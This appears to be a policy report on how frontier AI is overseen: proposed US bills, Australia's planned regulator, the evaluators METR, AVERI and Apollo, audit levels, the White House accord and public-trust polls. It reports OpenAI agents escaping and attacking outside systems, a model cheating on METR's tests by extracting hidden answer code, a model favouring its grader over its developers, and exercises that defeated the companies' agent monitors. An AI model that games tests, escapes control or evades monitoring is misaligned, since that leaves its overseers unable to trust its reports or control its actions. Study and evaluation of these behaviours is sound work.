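Under the proposed test, CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without its results. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on a single day in September. If CAISI had only enough people to test two of them in time, the developer of the third could have released it untested without breaking the rules.

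A test without a veto could still be valuable if CAISI had to publish its conclusions. A company that released a model after a public warning would have trouble defending itself in court if the model then caused harm. OpenAI proposes liability for severe harms in its blueprint, but only as a single principle, and leaves lawmakers to work out the details.

The Institute's other main worry is timing. Congress could override state laws at once, but CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests for dangers such as loss of control, and would develop them with the companies it was evaluating. In the meantime, there would be neither state laws nor a working federal system. The obvious remedy is to keep each state law in force until CAISI can do the work meant to replace it. Companies already follow the state laws, which weakens an objection OpenAI might raise, that they would have to follow two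 sets of rules for a while.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Members of Congress proposed two stronger systems in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require companies to get its approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could be an improvement, because a statute can require reasons, deadlines and appeals, and the public could see none of these in June.

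Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The sponsors also promise civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

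The rule on internal use fills an important gap. Most of the OpenAI agents that escaped in July were running an unreleased model, so a system that tested models only before release could have missed that model. But inspectors who work inside a company for years may adopt its point of view, as the FAA's managers sometimes adopted Boeing's. Regularly moving inspectors between companies would help.

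The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require some human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's November outline has a milder version, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. A separate House bill would only have CAISI monitor AI systems' ability to do such research, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

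| | OpenAI's blueprint | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | CAISI | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| When | Before release | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| Can the government block it? | No | Yes, because release needs approval | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden | Kept | Kept |

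Both bills would leave the final decision inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire. An administration could approve a model because it wanted it on the market, or delay models from a company it disliked. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, giving the decision to an independent commission would not eliminate either risk. Congress could reduce both by requiring the evaluators to publish their verdict before the secretary decides, so that any decision to overrule them would be public.

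Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to its first GPT-6 models in about three months.

The bills also have to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). Supporters will therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes.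 Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor so far, and the revised FRONTIER Act, a less prescriptive bill, has no formal Republican backer.

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia has gone further in principle but has settled fewer details. On 10 November its government announced it would pass a law covering every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The same day, it published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate.

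Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the government hasn't decided, including which companies the duties would cover, what an evaluation involves, how quickly incidents must be reported and how large the penalties will be.

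Assigning enforcement and technical advice to separate bodies is sensible. Companies may speak more freely to scientists who can't fine them, and the scientists have less reason to soften a finding because of its legal consequences. Australia is also considering "limited use" protections, which would restrict how a regulator could use information that a company volunteers about an incident. These could encourage early reports, but they shouldn't cover a company that volunteers something only after an outsider has discovered it.

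Australia's leverage is access to its market. A frontier company could decide that a country of fewer than 30 million people isn't worth the trouble, or the White House could ask the company not to cooperate, as it did with Britain. Australia would have more leverage if several countries adopted the same rules and accepted one another's evaluations.

### For and against public authority

The best argument for a government body is that a legislature has a better claim than a group of companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. A government can also bind every competitor at once. Schiff told an audience in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The planned Standards Authority can't solve that problem if a company is free to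 leave. People who distrust a public agency can challenge it through courts, hearings and elections. The incoming Democratic majorities have already promised to investigate AI companies and the administration.

The British institute got past the safeguards of every model it tested, so a government can evidently hire capable people, though pay and speed remain serious and common objections to government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This depends on funding, since a public tester with too few staff would either delay useful models or, under OpenAI's blueprint, let them through untested.

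Partisanship is a harder problem. A company can't earn money from a model until the government approves it, so an administration could demand favours in return. The James Madison Institute warns that these might begin with reasonable requests about safety and end with restrictions on speech. The events of June make this easy to imagine, but they also weaken the case for a private body as the solution. The White House used export controls to remove Anthropic's models, without needing an AI regulator, and it could do the same to a model that a private standards body had approved. A law that set out when the government may block a model and let a court quickly review the decision would restrain that power more than the status quo does.

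Governments also promote their own industries. Under the Great American AI Act, the government's standards institute, NIST, would promote American AI standards abroad, while CAISI, also in the Commerce Department, would evaluate American models. Britain wants its institute to secure the country a part in an industry led by American companies, so the government has reason to avoid offending them. An official in either country might hesitate to announce that the nation's best model, or its most important partner's, was unsafe. Such a finding would be harder to suppress if institutes in several countries tested the same model, which is one reason the restored British access also matters to Americans.

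## Private evaluators and auditors of frontier AI

Private nonprofits also examine frontier AI companies, and the best-known ones do it for free. This avoids the fees that made credit-rating agencies lenient before 2008. But these assessors need a company's invitation, and the company can usually limit what they examine and sometimes stop them from publishing. The White House accord of September 2026 and a new Illinois law should increase demand for audits, though companies will probably still choose their own auditors.

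### Who pays METR and AVERI

METR, the nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded, studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR says its funding comes mainly from foundations, individuals and charitable funds, with some money from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

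The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is much smaller. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) says it was founded on the principle that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing effective and universal. It has run one test but isn't mainly an auditor.

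| | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About $71 million in the six months to August 2026 | $7.5 million by January 2026 |
| Cash from frontier AI companies | Has taken none | Refuses it |
| Donations from those companies' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them, except from executives |
| Free use of the companies' models | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Fees for assessments | None | None for its one test |

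Brundage told The Decoder that some of AVERI's first donors were AI company employees who "know where the bodies are buried". They may well want more accountability, but many such employees own shares in their company, so METR's rule is safer. AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* also lists the advocacy group Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company as donors. Staff of both helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and an underwriter would probably gain business if more AI companies needed audits.

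Companies have more leverage over METR through access than through money, because they can't cut its budget but can refuse to show it unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models. METR wrote 12 of them with the developer's cooperation, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. So far, METR has mostly assessed models from the companies most willing to cooperate, though it has also run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

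The people involved often know one another. Barnes and Brundage both used to work at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate OpenAI for METR in 2026, had earlier published research with staff at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, and a field this small can't do much more.

### One review, from access to publication

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that AI able to do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous work, including building its own successors. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

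According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document on 6 March. It included the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two final versions of its review, one on the report as it stood and one that took Anthropic's planned corrections into account. METR published both on 8 May.

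The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with each of them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An outsider without access to Anthropic's correspondence could not have found this mistake.

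METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own test results and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Relying on public use is sensible for a model already on sale, but impossible before a release, when an outside assessment would do the most good. In March, METR (2026) had also drawn some confidence from public use when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the same model might act against people's intentions.

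A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from METR's review and, during this pilot phase, veto its publication, but Anthropic did neither. METR could have told readers about any redactions, and a veto would have been hard to hide because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism of its methods, but it doesn't show how the company would react to a finding that a model on sale was unsafe.

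### What a company can keep out of view

OpenAI had similar control over METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought (the working notes it writes as it solves a problem). In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. According to METR (2026), both sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and the review didn't change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

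METR had planned to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model succeeds at it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
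|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Although it had unusually good access, it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because a company that detects and reports obvious misbehaviour would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. A later model that seemed better behaved might just have learned to hide what it was doing. METR thinks tests of a finished model can't determine whether this has happened, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

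OpenAI withheld some of that access after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI published its own account the same day, saying that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. So OpenAI itself investigated what was probably the most important question, and outsiders couldn't check its answer.

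Apollo Research, another evaluator, wants outside assessors to inspect training. It worries that a tendency to deceive people could appear partway through training and then become hidden before the final tests. The assessors would test intermediate versions of a model, examine the training data and review how the company had responded to warning signs. They could do this while training continued, so it needn't delay a release.

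Apollo has already tried the first of these steps on an experimental OpenAI model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version followed the grader's preferences over the developers' 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo stands to benefit from the idea because it intends to carry out such assessments itself, but OpenAI's restriction on METR supports its argument.

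### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company has a better chance of noticing problems nobody thought to mention. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to host such evaluators, but the work METR has published came from shorter visits. Early that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it shared with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

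Both companies evidently will let outsiders look for embarrassing faults. But an outsider on one three-week assignment has much less access than an employee, who can attend meetings and follow up on something odd months later.

Evaluators would need a right to report as well as access. Some of Boeing's representatives knew about the MCAS simulator test but had no duty to tell the FAA. An evaluator inside an AI company would need written permission to report serious concerns to outsiders, such as a regulator, without first asking the company's lawyers.

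### A test whose questions Google couldn't see

Companies have decent reasons to limit evaluators' access. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys to public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, but when they test a model over the internet, they send those questions to the company that owns it, which could train its next model on them. The company could prevent this by giving the evaluator a copy of the model, but almost never does.

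In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tested a way around this problem using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. Google's model and AVERI's questions then went in encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

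The method isn't yet fully independent of Google, because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the enclave. The model also fit on a single chip, unlike the largest models. Encryption probably adds less than 5% to the computing cost, so the main expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and checking code.

AVERI took no payment for the test and gave Google its findings in confidence. The public learned how the test worked but not how safe Gemini was. This is understandable for a first trial, but the public would learn as little from an audit system that worked this way as from the confidential audits in Google's FARO plan.

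### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both find a company "safe" after looking at very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | Yes, as the best current practice |
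| 2 | More confidential evidence and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company manages its risks more generally | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Evidence on the full range of the company's systems and procedures, with little taken on trust | The same, with more confidence | No |
| 4 | Enough access to detect deliberate deception | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

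Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at Level 1. A company that lied carefully could probably still fool an auditor at that level.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can mislead. The public chatbot might be well controlled while staff use a more dangerous model internally, or while thieves copy the model from a poorly guarded server. Auditors should also state their assumptions, and their findings should lapse when those assumptions stop being true, for instance when the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter.

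To protect independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would also have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. METR already publishes its funding sources, but private contracts are still the norm.

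The waiting period would be the hardest rule to apply. A strict version would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, possibly including the founders of METR and AVERI when those organizations were new. Barring auditors from assessing a recent employer, or from joining a company they have just audited, would exclude fewer of these experts and still prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest.

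### What the White House accord asks for

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that each company should do four things:

- Monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
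- Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and make sure the fixes happen.

The outside auditor would assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company monitored only a tenth of the AI agents its staff use, and never meant to monitor the others, the auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. The report would go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish it.

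The accord has no penalties or deadlines. The task force's later date of 31 December is only for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it long before the auditor had examined anything.

### Can consumer law enforce the accord?

The Cato Institute approves of letting each company choose its own auditor without a government licence. It thinks this avoids the usual problems of licensing while giving auditors a chance to find faults before anyone gets hurt. If something goes wrong, the audit record could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or the harm was an accident.

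Cato also argues that the accord has more force than a voluntary promise usually has. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promises an audit and never gets one might be breaking the law.

Whether this would work depends on what the company did. If it had hired no auditor by 2028, the FTC could quote the accord's statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". The company could answer that the accord set no date, and the FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. The FTC would have a much easier case against a company that advertised a favourable audit that never took place. It would have the most trouble with a company that hired a friendly auditor and got a lenient report, because that company would have done what it promised.

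Cato has doubts too, because nobody has said what counts as "robust" controls, whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, or whether the government might respond to a violation with a ban like the one on Anthropic's models in June. The accord also doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". The newsletter AI Central complains that the companies agreed to less in the 308-word accord than their leaders had publicly demanded that same month. It also suspects the signatories of drafting future law in their own favour. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into regulations, and large companies that already have safety teams and board committees would meet such rules more easily than smaller competitors.

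This suspicion is reasonable, but AI Central goes too far in saying that every signatory already does everything on the list. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. The third commitment may therefore require something new from some of the six, and even a lenient auditor would be an improvement for a company that has never had one.

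### Who would license the auditors?

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028 and publish a summary. This goes further than California, which already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains.

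The Illinois law is better for outsiders than the accord because of the published summary. However, the developer commissions the audit, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor. Neither MINT Research nor Tam mentions any licence for auditors. If the state doesn't create one, a company could look for the least demanding firm that counts as independent. AVERI endorsed the bill, which will create demand for the kind of auditing AVERI promotes.

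In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act would both use independent verification organisations. In the usual version of this idea, the government licenses private assessors and AI companies must use one of them. The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and that regulator is the obvious candidate to issue the licences. But the bill would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the assessors might have little to check companies against except the companies' own policies.

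A body that licenses auditors can put them out of business by withdrawing their licences. A Commerce Department regulator could do this to an assessor that had embarrassed the administration or a company it favours. The planned Standards Authority would also certify auditors, which would give its three founders influence over who may audit them.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee accounting firms. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government agency would approve its standards. This would keep decisions about individual auditors further from both the AI companies and the White House, though politicians could still put pressure on the nonprofit through the agency.

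A licence wouldn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed auditor. In a reply on X about who had paid for the Gemini test, Brundage also raised the idea of financing large-scale auditing through a pool of industry money, or under a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports taking away the choice, at least when combined with repeat checks. Illinois could add such a rule before its first audits in 2028, if there are enough qualified auditors by then to make assignment practical.

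### METR and the Federal Trade Commission

Assessors can also come under government investigation. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency's investigation of AI companies covers METR as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). AI Central says the FTC planned to compel testimony from METR. In mid-October the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that outside organisations would receive subpoenas later.

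Later that month the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and unnamed people at other AI companies. METR is therefore part of the investigation, but neither METR nor the FTC appears to have confirmed that METR has received a demand.

The FTC's interest doesn't imply that METR did anything wrong. METR's investigators saw internal OpenAI records about one of the incidents, so they would be natural witnesses to what the company knew. A backstop regulator that couldn't question auditors would also have trouble catching bad ones.

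However, a nondisclosure agreement generally can't keep documents from a valid government demand. A company that expects METR's files to reach the FTC has a reason to show METR less, and METR can't make it show more. The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI each ran to more than 50 pages. Answering one would burden a nonprofit much more than either company, so an administration could also use such demands to punish an assessor whose findings it disliked.

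Congress could reduce both risks by requiring investigators to ask a company for its records first and go to its assessor only for what the company can't or won't supply. Legally requiring companies to admit evaluators would also help, because a company could no longer respond to a subpoena by shutting them out.

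## What surveys and experiments show about public trust in overseers

Nearly nine in ten Americans want independent checks on AI companies. Most also distrust the companies' leaders, and most doubt that the government can regulate AI. We know much less about whether Americans would trust a particular oversight body, since most people have probably never heard of the existing ones. In several experiments, people trusted research less when a company helped fund or run it, and safeguards restored only part of that trust.

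### Support for independent checks

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. They finished two days before the White House accord, so the poll doesn't measure reactions to it.

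This question is better than many because it mentions a downside. But it leaves out who would write the standards, who would pay, and what would happen to a company that failed to meet them. Respondents might have imagined different bodies, such as a government laboratory or a group of professors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could quote the 86% in support of their planned Standards Authority, and Senator Schiff could quote it in support of a federal regulator.

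Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one, and 89% wanted companies to have to publish the results of their safety tests. Several current plans would give the public only part of what it wants, since neither the accord nor Google's plan would make companies publish their audits, and OpenAI's blueprint wouldn't let CAISI block a release.

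Support for these measures hardly differs by party. Verasight found that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans wanted companies to publish test results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found gaps of only two to six points on its main safety questions. The Institute is an advocacy group, and some of its questions were easy to agree with, such as whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, which 86% wanted. Democrats were keener on government-led standards and international coordination, and Republicans on measures presented as national security.

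Most people also want the government involved. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a nationally representative survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. A standards body with no government overseer would not fit well with these preferences.

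### Little trust in companies or government

Other survey questions were more directly about trust. Pew Research Center published *Americans and AI 2026* in June 2026, and the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* summarises its findings on regulation. Fox News polled registered voters in January. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that Bentley University and Gallup asked about businesses in general.

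| Poll (all 2026) | Whom it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Leaders of AI companies | 24% have a lot of trust or some; 74% have little or none |
| Pew, June (University of Georgia) | US companies, to develop AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence |
| Pew, June (University of Georgia) | US government, to regulate AI | 67% have little or no confidence |
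| Fox News, January | Federal government, to regulate AI properly | 63% lack faith in it |
| Bentley-Gallup (Semafor) | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% trust them |
| AP-NORC, October (Los Angeles Times) | The two main parties, on AI | About 40% trust neither |

Quinnipiac asked the same people both questions, so if 86% support independent standards and 74% have little or no trust in the companies' leaders, at least 60% hold both views (86 + 74 − 100). For most Americans, "independent" therefore probably has to mean independent of those leaders, which is a problem for a body that the leaders set up and pay for.

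When Verasight asked about rules drafted by the industry, 43% of respondents said they were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said mainly to protect the public. Nearly half gave some other answer, and a well-designed oversight body might still persuade them.

Pew asked about one job for the government and a different one for companies, so its figures don't show that Americans trust companies more than the government. Someone could doubt that Congress will write good rules for AI and still want Congress to have the final say over what companies do.

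One poll did make people choose who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the answers of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Although industry was the most popular single answer, 61% chose some part of government and disagreed only about which part. The interviews also took place seven months before OpenAI's agents escaped. An independent body, the option that now matters most, apparently wasn't offered, since the reported answers account for nearly everyone.

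CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026 and found that people wanted companies and government to manage AI together (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most didn't expect companies to manage it responsibly by themselves. A supervised self-regulator would fit that preference, but so would a government agency that tests models with the companies' help.

### Which government people have in mind

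Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI in Pew's June survey. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports a similar pattern, with Democrats and independents doubtful and Republicans divided. Yet Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, most likely because many Democrats distrust the Trump administration more than they distrust regulation.

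Fox found that the share of voters without faith in federal regulation of AI had changed little since 2023, although the presidency changed parties in January 2025. Democrats may have lost faith while a similar number of Republicans gained it. If so, a body that people associate with the president would lose one party's trust and gain the other's whenever the presidency changed parties. Confidence within each party is also limited, as only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

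Voters are also split on working with other countries. In May, 51% favoured coordinating AI rules internationally and 49% preferred that the United States act independently, according to Fox News (2026). About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and about six in ten Republicans didn't. The question was only about making rules, and someone who wants American rules might still welcome British scientists' second opinion on a model.

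All of these polls were American, so they can't show whether people in Germany or India would accept a safety certificate from an American body. Nguyen and colleagues expect those countries' governments to be reluctant to accept one. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British surveys, found that people in both countries may be more concerned than optimistic about AI, but it cautions against generalising to other parts of the world.

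### Asking about a body few people know

A poll about "independent testing" doesn't measure trust in METR, CAISI or the planned Standards Authority, and asking about them by name wouldn't help much yet. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of respondents answer "not sure" to some questions about AI, even though Pew asks only about general attitudes and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". Many people asked about CAISI would either say they weren't sure or react to the words "standards" and "innovation" in its full name.

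Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge AI safety. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic, so more than half chose neither. The administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic by July, so some Republicans may have been siding with the president rather than judging who understands AI safety. An oversight body that became well known through a dispute with the White House might get the same reaction.

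A more useful poll would describe an oversight body in two or three sentences, including who pays for it and who can dismiss its leaders, and then ask whether people would rely on its findings. If different respondents read different descriptions, the poll would also be an experiment. Researchers have already run experiments like this with medicine and food.

### How doctors read industry-funded trials

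Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 internists short summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. Some trials were rigorous, while others had weaknesses such as high dropout rates. The researchers also randomly varied the funding disclosure, so that some summaries named a drug company, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, and some disclosed no outside funder.

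The doctors recognised good methods and were most willing to prescribe the drugs from the most rigorous trials. But American Medical News (2012) reported that they were nearly 30% less likely to have confidence in a company-funded trial than in the same trial with no disclosed funder. They were only 52% as likely to prescribe the drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

These comparisons are odds ratios, so they make the effect sound somewhat larger than it was. If half of the doctors would have prescribed a drug after an NIH-funded trial, an odds ratio of 0.52 means that about a third would have prescribed it after an identical trial funded by a company, which is still a big difference for one line about funding.

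The study's design may have enlarged the effect. According to NEJM Clinician, the version with company funding also gave the lead author financial ties to the company, so the doctors may have objected to those ties as well as to the funding. The doctors also knew the study was about funding disclosures, and some may have wanted to appear sceptical.

Later trials didn't clearly confirm the result. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence, though it couldn't rule out a small one. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a 2019 trial with Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable they thought a trial was, but that they were more critical when the trial reported that the drug worked. Doctors' distrust of industry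 money seems to vary a good deal between groups, so we shouldn't assume that every expert audience will dismiss an AI evaluation because a company paid for it.

### Adding Kellogg's to a research team

Most people who hear about an AI oversight body will have no training in its subject, so experiments with the general public are more relevant. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Each person read about one of 15 research teams, made up of one or more of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit.

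People then rated seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7, such as whether the team would hide findings that its members disliked. The average gave a score for perceived fairness. A second experiment asked 627 people about possible benefits of genetically modified grain, with the FDA as the government partner. This table shows how much each partner changed the fairness score:

| Partner | Trans fats | Modified grain |
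|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| Purdue University | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Government agency | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | +0.41 | +0.27 |

In the trans fat experiment, each of the eight teams that included Kellogg's had a lower average score than any of the seven teams without it. Kellogg's alone scored 3.64, the Union of Concerned Scientists alone scored 5.42, and the two together scored 4.18. Adding all three other partners to Kellogg's raised its score to 4.56. People who thought a team was less fair were also less willing to change their diet because of its results or to say that the government should pay attention to them.

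Besley and colleagues then asked 222 people to explain their views of a trans fat team in their own words. When the team included Kellogg's, 77% said something negative, compared with 28% when it didn't. About 30% of those who read about a team with Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep the company honest, though some only hoped so.

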